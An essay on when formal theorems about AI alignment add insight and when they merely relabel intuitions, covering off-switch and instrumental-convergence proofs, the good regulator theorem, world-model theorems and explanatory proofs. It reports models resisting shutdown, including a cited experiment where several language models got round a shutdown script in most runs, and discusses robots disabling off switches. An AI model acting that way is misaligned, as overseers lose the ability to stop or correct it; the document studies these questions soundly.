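# Formalizing Intuitions About AI Alignment: When a Theorem Adds Insight and When It Relabels

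## How an informal claim becomes a theorem

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of this work consists of experiments in which researchers train models, test them and examine their inner workings. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers take a claim about how intelligent machines would behave, replace its ordinary words with exact definitions and premises, and prove a conclusion from them. This process is called formalization, and researchers often apply it to claims they already believed.

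Some of the resulting theorems concern machines far more capable than any in existence, so nobody can experiment on these machines. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that anyone who wants methods of control ready in advance must reason about agents without knowing how engineers will build them, which is hard to do without theory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, used chess to argue that people can predict some things about a superhuman machine, contrary to a common objection. A person facing a far stronger chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict very confidently who will win. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds a reason for theory that applies to present systems too. People already ask what an AI agent was trying to do when it books the wrong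 flight, and a precise definition of "goal" would let them measure the answer. Alignment researchers disagree about how much the field needs theorems, but those who prove them all follow the same three steps: they choose definitions, prove something, and translate the result back into a claim about real systems.

### The terms

A short proof about even numbers illustrates four general mathematical terms. A *definition* fixes what a word means. Here, a number is even if it is twice a whole number. A *premise* is a statement taken as given, here that x and y are both even. A *proof* is a chain of steps in which each follows from what came before. Since x is 2a and y is 2b for some whole numbers a and b, x + y is 2(a + b). A *theorem* is the statement at the end of the chain, here that the sum of two even numbers is even.

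Five more come from the study of decisions.

- A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers: coffee 1, tea 0.6, no drink 0.
- *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability: a 90 per cent chance of coffee and a 10 per cent chance of nothing comes to 0.9.
- A *reward function* gives a score to each state or action, either to train an agent or to model its goals: 1 point when the cup reaches the desk, 0 at all other times.
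- A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation: if the jug is empty, refill it; otherwise pour.
- A *Markov decision process* is a model of a world in which an agent acts step by step. It has states, actions, a reward function and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state, which depend on nothing earlier: a robot in the kitchen that heads for the office arrives with probability 0.95 and gets stuck in the corridor with probability 0.05.

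A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. This formalization simplifies heavily. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a tension throughout artificial intelligence between how widely a model applies and how easy it is to analyze mathematically.

### Deciding what the words mean

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that a robot sent only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead". The claim that the robot would protect itself is one case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. To turn the claim into a theorem, someone has to settle at least four things that the English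 wording leaves open.

One choice is how to define wanting. The usual definition is that an agent wants coffee if it maximizes expected utility and coffee has high utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it faces challenges from risk aversion and from goods that have no common measure. Levine compares this definition with one from neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe, and the agent acts to bring those observations about. The two definitions are nearly the same, except that the second also gives the agent a direct reason to gather information, so a robot that fits it might look around the kitchen when an expected utility maximizer would just pour the coffee.

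There is also a difference between wanting something outright and wanting it given that someone has asked for something else. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates this with a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers to drop it given that its owner has asked. A coffee robot could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. A definition of wanting that covers only unconditional preferences cannot represent that second preference.

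"Off" also needs a definition. Martin and colleagues compared two definitions of an agent's death. In the first, the environment stops sending the agent input, so the agent takes no more actions. In the second, the agent enters a state it can never leave, where it always receives the same input and a reward of 0. They proved that an agent maximizing total reward behaves identically under both, which is some reassurance that neither definition is arbitrary.

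They then found that the agent's behaviour depends on how its rewards compare with the 0 assigned to death. An agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death if its rewards are all positive, because staying alive is worth more than 0. If the rewards are shifted down until all are negative, the agent seeks death, because 0 is now the best score available. In standard models, such a shift doesn't change behaviour. The coffee robot shows how easily someone could make this shift by accident. A robot that gets 1 point for delivering the cup misses out on that point if it is off. Suppose the robot instead loses 1 point for every minute its owner waits, but none once it is off. It would then lose 5 points on a five-minute trip to the kitchen but none by switching itself off. Most people would describe both robots as wanting the coffee fetched.

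The definition also has to specify how the shutdown happens. A physical button that anyone might press is easy to model. Thorstad prefers a shutdown request, which may or may not involve a button, and considers only cases where continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. That is a different problem, because a catastrophe would interfere with many goals, including fetching coffee.

A theorem must specify which agents the claim covers. Russell's robot has one goal, but a realistic agent may have several. Thorstad observes that staying on can help with one goal without helping with the whole set, if the set also includes respect for what people want. Even an agent whose only goal is to shut down can have a reason to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gives itself credit for each step towards shutdown as though the step were the goal, so it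 can do better by taking steps for ever and never finishing.

The last decision is how likely the behaviour has to be. "An agent that wants coffee" might mean some agent, every agent or most agents. One example is enough to prove a claim about some agent, and one counterexample refutes a claim about every agent. A claim about most agents needs a way of counting or weighting goals. The power-seeking theorems supply one, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds it inadequate.

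### Proving it

Suppose a robot earns 1 point when the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise. Once switched off, it stays off and earns 0. With probability p, someone presses the off switch before the coffee arrives. The robot can leave the switch alone or disable it first, and disabling it always works and carries no penalty. The robot always delivers the coffee unless it is switched off.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected total reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p. If it disables the switch, its expected total reward is 1. When p is 0.01, for example, leaving the switch alone yields 0.99 and disabling it yields 1. So whenever p is greater than 0, every optimal policy disables the switch.

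That is a theorem, though a very small one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains an even shorter version. Being switched off brings zero reward from then on, so if carrying on is worth more than zero, the optimal agent carries on. Alone, this is close to *relabeling*, a formalization that renames a claim without telling anyone something they could not already say or infer. The premise is that carrying on is worth more, and the conclusion is that an agent which always picks what is worth more will carry on. But the paper uses this result as one step towards a contradiction with the requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues had set for agents that accept correction.

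Proving is the easiest of the three steps to check, and AI is reducing the work it takes. While Levine was preparing his survey, an AI model found a gap in the published proof of a theorem by Andrew Critch about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and other researchers have proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. No such check exists for whether the definitions capture the intended claim. Levine imagines a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a statement weaker than the one the mathematician had in mind.

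### Translating back

In 2019 several researchers argued about what the theorem implies for a real robot, in a public Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy Markov decision process much like the one above, except that the robot's button switches off the human. He said that pressing it was necessarily part of the optimal solution, however small the chance of interference, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

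Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, did not dispute the mathematics. He replied that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has brought the coffee. He is right about the toy model, because after delivery every action scores 0 and the robot has no reason to guard anything. He also said that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. That amounts to rejecting the premise that coffee is the only thing with a reward attached. Russell answered that companies attach rewards to the wrong thing all the time, and gave the example of Facebook itself, which had maximized clicks. Whether engineers will do the same with far more powerful systems depends on engineers and companies, so no proof about the robot can settle it.

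The neuroscientist Tony Zador questioned whether attacking the human is optimal, since humans might retaliate. We can add this objection to the model by letting c be the chance that tampering with the switch itself ruins the errand. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − c, and the robot does it only if c is smaller than p. Russell's phrase "however small" therefore holds only if tampering carries no risk. Russell replied that he had described only the model as he defined it, which is a fair defence of the theorem but does not resolve Zador's doubt about real robots.

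Alexander Turner, who was then trying to prove general results on the subject, wrote in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he did not think people had significantly changed their minds. He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's goal. He later added a warning about his own work, which had treated reward functions as specifying goals. In a trained system, reward adjusts behaviour during training, and the system may end up pursuing something else. Levine cites the standard example of a video-game agent rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it kept doing so when the experimenters moved the coin.

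Experiments on real systems give limited help with this step. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. That looks like the coffee robot's behaviour. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A robot with a fixed coffee reward would not respond to such an instruction. The instruction may have changed the models' goal, but then the theorem is compatible with either result, and the prediction depends entirely on which goal one attributes to the model.

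### What the proof can add

People believed the coffee claim before anyone proved it. Russell called his toy model trivial to construct, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that their theorems on resource-gathering "will seem trivial" to readers who find the informal argument obvious. They noted that other readers found the argument preposterous, and claimed to have shown it correct only to the extent that their simple models apply to reality. If some readers already agree and others reject the model, it is reasonable to ask what purpose the proof serves.

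*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives one reason to think formalization can be useful, because it exposed an informal argument's unstated assumption that the robot is certain what the human wants. The researchers complained that the debate had relied largely on informal arguments, so they set up a decision problem between a human and a robot and varied its parts. A robot that is certain what the human wants has reason to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure, and treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the human wants, can have reason to leave the switch working.

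A formalization can produce several things of this kind:

- a hidden premise, which the informal argument needed and did not state, such as the robot's certainty about its goal;
- a conflict between requirements, as when nobody can have a robot that maximizes the coffee score and also leaves a freely disabled switch alone;
- a threshold, such as the point where the risk of tampering equals the risk of interference;
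- a procedure, when the proof doubles as a method someone can carry out, as in a theorem Levine describes whose proof recovers an agent's model of the world from its choices;
- an explanation of why the claim holds, here that a robot with no survival instinct can still have a reason to stay on.

It can also go wrong in ways that a correct proof does nothing to prevent:

- the author puts the conclusion into a definition, for instance by scoring "off" as the worst possible outcome and then deriving that agents avoid it;
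- the model is of the wrong thing, such as a perfect planner standing in for a trained network that plans imperfectly;
- the theorem is too general, covering every possible program and so telling engineers little about the ones they might build;
- the claim about real systems borrows authority from the proof, and readers give the translation a certainty that only the mathematics has earned.

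## Choosing definitions, and conclusions hidden in them

A proof that agents avoid being switched off is obviously circular if "off" is scored as the worst possible outcome. Most definitions that contain their own conclusions are harder to spot. Every exact definition differs a little from the ordinary meaning of the word it replaces, and many of these differences are harmless or even useful. Readers need a way to tell a definition that makes a claim more precise from one that assumes it.

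### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one *explication*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted four things from the new concept, all of them matters of degree:

- *similarity*: it should still serve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose at hand;
- *exactness*: clear rules should govern it, often logical or mathematical ones;
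- *fruitfulness*: it should help people state general laws, or connect with theories that already work;
- *simplicity*: among concepts that do equally well on the rest, the simplest is best.

Carnap's other criteria for a good explication can outweigh similarity to the original concept. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a concept of fish that excluded whales was more useful to them. Carnap also allowed a concept to have several explications for different purposes, rather than a single correct one.

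Carnap's own work on confirmation shows what explication can uncover. Two rules about evidence look harmless but together imply that any statement confirms any other. The first rule is that evidence for a claim also confirms whatever follows from that claim. The second is that it also confirms any stronger claim from which the original follows. For example, "the kettle is on" and "Mars has two moons" are unrelated. The kettle statement confirms itself, so by the second rule it confirms the stronger statement that the kettle is on and Mars has two moons. By the first rule, it then confirms that Mars has two moons. Carnap separated two meanings of "confirms": evidence can make a hypothesis probable, or it can make it more probable than before. A barometer reading that lowers the chance of rain from 95 to 90 per cent leaves rain probable but counts against it. The first rule is right for "makes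 probable", but the second gets its appeal from "makes more probable", so the argument only works by switching meanings halfway.

P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. (Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that this familiar summary is unfair to Strawson.) Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing of value is lost if such a problem disappears when someone states it exactly.

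That is a reasonable reply about some problems in philosophy, but I doubt it helps much with alignment. Whether a robot will let people switch it off is a question about the robot's behavior, not a confusion about words. If a theorem defines "off" or "wants" differently from what the engineer means, it doesn't answer the engineer's question.

The best answer to Strawson is probably the successful explication of calculation by fixed rules. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of what a person could calculate by following such rules with pencil and paper. Alonzo Church proposed an exact definition using a notation for functions, Kurt Gödel proposed one using systems of equations, and Alan Turing proposed one using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The three definitions look very different, but logicians soon proved that they pick out the same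 functions. This is good evidence that the definitions capture something besides a choice of notation.

Agreement alone did not persuade everyone, since three definitions can share a mistake. Gödel was unconvinced when he had only Church's proposal and his own. Turing's step-by-step analysis of what a human clerk does when calculating changed his mind. Turing's definition was also useful immediately, because he used it to prove that no mechanical procedure can decide which statements of logic are valid. Definitions in alignment rarely converge like this. The two definitions of an agent's death in the previous section agree about how a reward-maximizing agent behaves, but researchers still work with rival definitions of power.

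### Definitions that survive optimization

Alignment researchers often want a definition to meet a requirement that Carnap did not list, which is that it keeps working under pressure from a powerful optimizer. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, calls a mathematical definition that does this a "true name". His example is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever adversary recovers the secrets anyway, using more elaborate statistics. Zero *mutual information* means that the leaked signal does not reduce anyone's uncertainty about the internal signals, so ensuring it would have stopped any adversary, however clever.

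A small calculation shows the gap between the two. Let the internal signal be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be its square. The correlation is exactly zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel. Yet anyone who hears a leaked 0 knows that the internal signal was 0, and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Both definitions are exact and both are simple. Only one of them rules out every attack through the radio channel. (Neither covers an adversary who measures the device's power consumption.)

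A commenter objected that nobody could confirm that the mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth answered that the trouble with proxies comes from how they generalize, and that approximation alone does little harm. This is easy to check. If a proxy score never differs from the true value by more than ε, the outcome with the best proxy score has a true value within 2ε of the best available, however hard anyone optimizes. There is no such guarantee for a proxy that is only correlated with the true value, because it can be accurate in ordinary cases and very wrong in the cases an optimizer seeks out.

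Wentworth's "acid test" for a true name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems that satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. The test is demanding, and he concedes that people sometimes manage without it. Manufacturers, for example, learned to produce good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. Many of the concepts alignment needs have no definition that passes the test. As late as May 2026, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* was still looking for a definition of "manipulation" that would pass this kind of test.

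### Two tests for relabeling

A definition can meet all of Carnap's criteria and still leave a particular theorem empty. A formalization *relabels* an informal claim when the theorem excludes no case that the informal claim left open and its conclusion, with the definitions written out in full, is a premise or an immediate restatement of one.

Each half gives a test. The first test is to replace every defined term in the theorem with its definition and check whether the conclusion only restates the premise. The short shutdown theorem in the previous section fails, because its conclusion is the same as its premise once "optimal" is written out as "does whatever is worth most".

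The second test is whether the proof rules out any situation that someone who believed the informal claim would have thought possible. Russell's claim about the coffee robot left open whether the robot would disable its switch even when tampering was riskier than leaving the switch alone. The version of the model that includes a tampering risk rules this out. The exclusion has to come from the proof, so an author who defines "agent" to leave out awkward cases has not ruled anything out. A formalization that fails only one of the tests deserves a closer look before anyone dismisses it.

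The first test checks whether substitution alone produces the conclusion, before any further reasoning. This seems to condemn all of mathematics, since the premises of any valid proof already contain the theorem. Gottlob Frege considered this problem in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He agreed that definitions contain the conclusions people draw from them, but as a seed contains a plant, not as a house contains its beams. The test detects only conclusions contained like beams, which are visible on inspection, and not those that take further reasoning to reach.

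Frege's comparison leaves open what the growing adds, a puzzle that the logician Jaakko Hintikka called the "scandal of deduction". People learn things from proofs. On a natural view, though, a statement carries information by ruling out possibilities, and a valid conclusion rules out nothing that its premises haven't already ruled out, so it should carry no new information. Hintikka's answer starts from Church and Turing's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide which statements are valid. A reasoner therefore has no general way to tell which of the possibilities it can describe are real. Proofs remove possibilities that only seemed real, and Hintikka defined a measure of information that increases as this happens.

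His measure is not entirely satisfactory, because it assigns a score of zero to all reasoning that uses only "and", "or" and "not", some of which is very hard. But the basic idea is enough to make the second test usable. The cases to list are those a sensible person could not have ruled out before seeing the proof, even if logic already ruled them out. The same theorem can therefore be informative to one reader and only a relabeling to another, and I do not see how to avoid this.

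### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. If they were right, engineers would have to build a model of any system they wanted to control well, and neuroscientists would know that the brain contains a model of what it controls.

In their setup, a system is in some state, such as the weather around a house, and a regulator takes an action, such as turning on the heating. The state and the action together determine an outcome, such as the indoor temperature. A regulator is good if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and equals zero when one outcome is certain. This already differs from the ordinary meaning of "good". *A Straightforward Explanation of the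 Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F almost without fail, which counts as good under this definition.

The main step of the proof shows that a good regulator never randomizes between actions with different outcomes. In an example from the same explanation, the system has three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome A. In the third it tosses a coin between an action that gives A and one that gives B. Outcome A then has probability 5/6 and B has 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses A instead, the entropy falls to zero. The same reasoning works in general, because shifting probability towards the more likely outcome always lowers the entropy. A good regulator might still randomize between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded this as needless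 complexity and considered only the simplest good regulators, which never randomize.

They concluded that the simplest good regulator's action is a function of the system's state, which is all they meant by "model". Under this definition, the theorem means that the state determines the action of a good regulator that never randomizes needlessly. Most of this was already in the premises. The step about entropy is a small but real result, showing that removing the randomness makes the regulator no worse. It has nothing to do with models in the sense that interests an engineer or a neuroscientist.

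The theorem also fails the second test. The informal claim excludes good regulators that have no model, so a serious proof should show that none exist. Thobani describes such a regulator in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. A golfer keeps the putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The putter is a perfect regulator, and its action is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the putter is therefore a model of the hole's position, so the counterexample satisfies the theorem.

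The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that an ordinary thermostat, the standard example of a regulator, does not do this. It senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, but not the weather. Others replied that the theorem can be made to fit by treating the thermostat as a series of separate moments, but Kennaway was not persuaded.

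After surveying many possible definitions of a model, Conant and Ashby remarked that one could make almost any assertion and "then ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They believed that their own definition was natural enough to avoid this problem. Later readers often did not look at the definition. Thobani cites a paper in which Martin Seligman and colleagues appeal to the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they mean something that can simulate possible futures. The theorem's proof does not support the claim that the brain needs models of this kind.

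Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) tries to repair the theorem by changing the setup so that information arrives twice. The regulator is like a doctor who reads a patient's file in the morning, keeps only a short note, and learns in the afternoon which decision she has to make. Wentworth assumes that the regulator decides optimally, its note stores as little as possible, and the possible decisions are varied enough. He proves that the note must then be equivalent to the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states after reading the file.

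This is much closer to what people mean by a model. The first test still finds much of the conclusion in the definition of "varied enough", which means that whenever two files justify different probabilities, at least one afternoon decision would come out differently. It follows almost immediately that the doctor needs different notes for the two files. But the repaired theorem passes the second test, because it excludes optimal regulators that throw the relevant information away, and its conditions explain why the golfer, who faces only one decision, doesn't need to know anything.

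Thobani lists three responses to a definition that turns out to cover too much: find a better definition, give up the concept, or accept that the concept is broader than anyone thought. Wentworth chose the first. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) is closer to the third. In its version of the theorem, an outside observer attributes the model to the system, and the model may be trivial.

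### Agents that are good at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a similar conclusion from different definitions. They rejected the 1970 theorem for much the same reason as its other critics, saying that a policy without randomness is not meaningful evidence of a model. For them a world model is an estimate, with a known maximum error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Their main premises are these:

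- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other;
- the agent sees the whole state and does not randomize;
- a goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* n is the length of the longest one;
- on every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

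Let P be the true probability of some transition. Then an observer who sees only the agent's choices can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The robot from the previous section heads for the office and arrives with probability 0.95. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.03. Greater depth shrinks the error, even for an agent that fails often. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047 with the same n and δ. That is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about the transition.

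The proof is a procedure for computing the estimate. The observer offers the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press the left button and then reach the office on at most r of 100 trips, or press the right button and then reach it on more than r of them. Its first action shows which alternative it has chosen. The observer repeats this for every r from 0 to 100. When r is 94, the robot has a 0.62 probability of arriving more than 94 times, so a perfect robot presses the right button. When r is 95, it has a 0.56 probability of arriving at most 95 times, so it presses the left. The observer sees the switch at 95 and concludes that the robot arrives about 95 per cent of the time.

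A failure rate makes the switching point less exact. At r = 95 the worse alternative succeeds with probability 0.44, which is more than 70 per cent of the better one's 0.56. A robot with a δ of 0.3 may therefore choose the worse alternative at 95 and switch at 96 instead. It cannot choose wrongly at 94, because the gap between the two probabilities is too large.

Once the procedure is laid out, this theorem can also seem trivial. The goals are bets on how often the robot will arrive. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes them as goals that encode information about the transition probability, though not as a criticism. If being "general" includes being good at betting on the transition probabilities, it is hardly surprising that a general agent's bets reveal them.

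I think the charge is about half right. Once the definitions are substituted in, the premise is about chances of success and the conclusion is about an observer's estimate. Getting from one to the other still takes three modest steps: showing that the agent can always return to the starting state for another trip, finding where the switch occurs, and working out how far a given failure rate can move it.

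The theorem does better on the second test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model. The theorem rules out agents that handle long goals of this kind well but whose behaviour carries no accurate information about the environment. Cifuentes extends this result to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues also found that the informal claim, that every successful agent needs a world model, does not hold for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, since it only needs to know which action is best, not by how much.

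The more serious weakness is the premise that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent without memory will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This only partly undermines the premise, since an agent without memory cannot count its trips, and Richens and colleagues allow their agents to remember everything. Lu and colleagues also give a local version, in which competence at goals about one transition yields an estimate of that transition's probability alone. With the robot's figures, this version cuts the maximum error from 0.03 to about 0.01. However, their certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge only of transitions whose probabilities we already know.

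Experiments suggest the premise is stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at roughly the rate in the formula.

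*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* considers an agent with a more ordinary goal, maximizing a single reward function over states. Its policy contains log₂ m bits of information about the environment for each state, where m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. The betting goals make full recovery possible, but few real tasks resemble them.

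The conclusion also depends on what "contain" means. The paper was first titled *General agents need world models*, and the later title, which replaces "need" with "contain", is safer. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Thobani would require more, because on his account a model has to make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

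Richens and colleagues mention a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, however mistaken, rather than assuming that it succeeds in reality. The same procedure then recovers that model. They acknowledge that this assumes the agent has a world model, so the variant fails the first test as a proof that world models exist. It may still be more useful to an overseer, who would often rather know what an agent believes about its surroundings than have another estimate of those surroundings.

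## What makes a proof explain its theorem

Both tests for relabeling check what a theorem adds to a claim people already believed. A theorem can add little and still have a useful proof, if the proof shows why the claim is true. Philosophers call such a proof *explanatory*, but they disagree about what makes it so. The standard example comes from school arithmetic.

### Two proofs of one formula

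The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One proof uses *induction*, which establishes a statement for the first number and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The formula is right for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is right for n, then adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula for n + 1.

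The other proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath:

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

According to Wilhelm's *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, most people find the second proof more explanatory. One likely reason is that induction confirms a formula someone has already guessed, while pairing produces it. Pairing also shows that the result depends on equal spacing. In the sum 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, every column comes to 18, so the total is 4 × 18/2 = 36. With the squares 1, 4 and 9, the columns come to 10, 8 and 10, so the proof fails. Induction works for squares too if someone supplies the right formula, so it doesn't show that spacing matters.

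Wilhelm, however, quotes James Robert Brown, who thinks induction probably explains this formula better than a picture does, because the step from n to n + 1 is what best characterizes the whole numbers. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, thinks induction falls just short of explaining, because it treats the first case differently from all the others. He had earlier argued more strongly against induction, as D'Alessandro reports in *Explanation in Mathematics*. An inductive proof can start at 5, instead of at 1, and work both up and down. If both versions explained the result, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5 and the case of 5 would help explain the case of 1, which is circular. Alan Baker replied that the version starting at 5 is more fragmented, so it may explain less.

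### Philosophers' accounts

Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a *characterizing property*, which sets an object apart from others in its family. A reader should also be able to see how the theorem changes or fails when another member of the family replaces the object. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes Steiner's proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 equaled a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way, and a square contains each prime an even number of times. So a² contains an even number of 2s and 2b² contains an odd number, and they cannot be equal.

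Replacing 2 with 3 and counting factors of 3 proves that √3 is irrational. The argument should fail for 4, since √4 is 2, and it does, because 4b² contains an even number of factors of 2 and so there is no contradiction. The better-known proof, which assumes that a/b is in lowest terms and then shows that a and b are both even, also fails for 4, but the reader has to search for the step that is wrong.

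Steiner never defined a "family", and D'Alessandro reports that most philosophers now reject his account as a general theory. *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, by Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu, presents an explanatory proof that they say Steiner's account cannot handle. Lange gives two counterexamples. An inductive proof that the product of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6 adapts easily to four numbers and 24, yet Lange thinks it only partly explains the result, because it treats the first case separately. By contrast, he thinks that folding an isosceles trapezoid down the middle explains why two mirror-image lines across it are equal, but that proof doesn't adapt to a lopsided trapezoid, which lacks the symmetry. This failure counts against Steiner's definition, though readers can still learn something from it about what the result depends on.

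Philip Kitcher held that a proof explains its theorem if it follows one of the argument patterns in the best available collection, the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns across a whole body of knowledge. Hafner and Mancosu tested this view against work on *real closed fields*, number systems that share the elementary algebra of the real numbers. One very economical method proves a statement for the real numbers and then cites a general theorem to transfer it to all the other systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts that the mathematician Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his book because outside the real numbers "they do not explain" the result. A proof can therefore be economical without explaining its theorem.

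On Lange's own account, a proof explains a result if it traces the result's striking feature to a similar feature of the set-up. Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and someone flips the coin 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 then has the same chance, 1/2001. One proof shows this by repeated integration, with nearly everything cancelling at the end. Another uses a random-number generator to produce 2,001 numbers between 0 and 1. The first number is p, and each later number decides one toss, which is heads if the number is below p. When the numbers are put in order of size, the first is equally likely to be in any place. Its place fixes the number of heads, so every number of heads is equally likely.

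The second proof traces the evenness of the answer to an evenness in the set-up. It also shows that the answer depends on p coming from the same generator as the tosses. If the coin were always fair, that would no longer hold, and the chance of 1,000 heads would be about 1.8 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent.

Lange's account can distinguish between proofs that are almost identical. One way to sum the numbers from 1 to n is to pair them within a single list, matching 1 with n, 2 with n − 1 and so on. If n is odd, the middle number is left over and has to be handled separately. The odd and even cases then give the same formula, apparently by luck. Writing the list twice, forwards and backwards, covers both cases at once, because the numbers are symmetric around (n + 1)/2 whether or not that is one of them.

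On this account, a result with nothing striking about it has no explanation beyond its proof. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, object with the example of Euclid's lemma, which says that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. This looked too basic to need explaining until algebraists studied number systems in which some numbers that cannot be factored further divide a product without dividing any of its factors. The lemma holds for whole numbers because they factor into primes in only one way. The objection matters for alignment because a hidden premise is usually something nobody had found striking.

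Counterfactual accounts borrow from theories of causation. Oxygen helps explain a fire because the fire would go out without it, whereas removing the nitrogen would make no difference. On these accounts, one mathematical fact explains another if the second would have been false had the first been false, but not vice versa. But mathematical facts could not have been false, so it is unclear what "if 13 were not prime" describes. Some philosophers appeal to impossible worlds to make sense of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that the explaining fact can meaningfully vary, while Lange finds that too many of these conditionals count as true.

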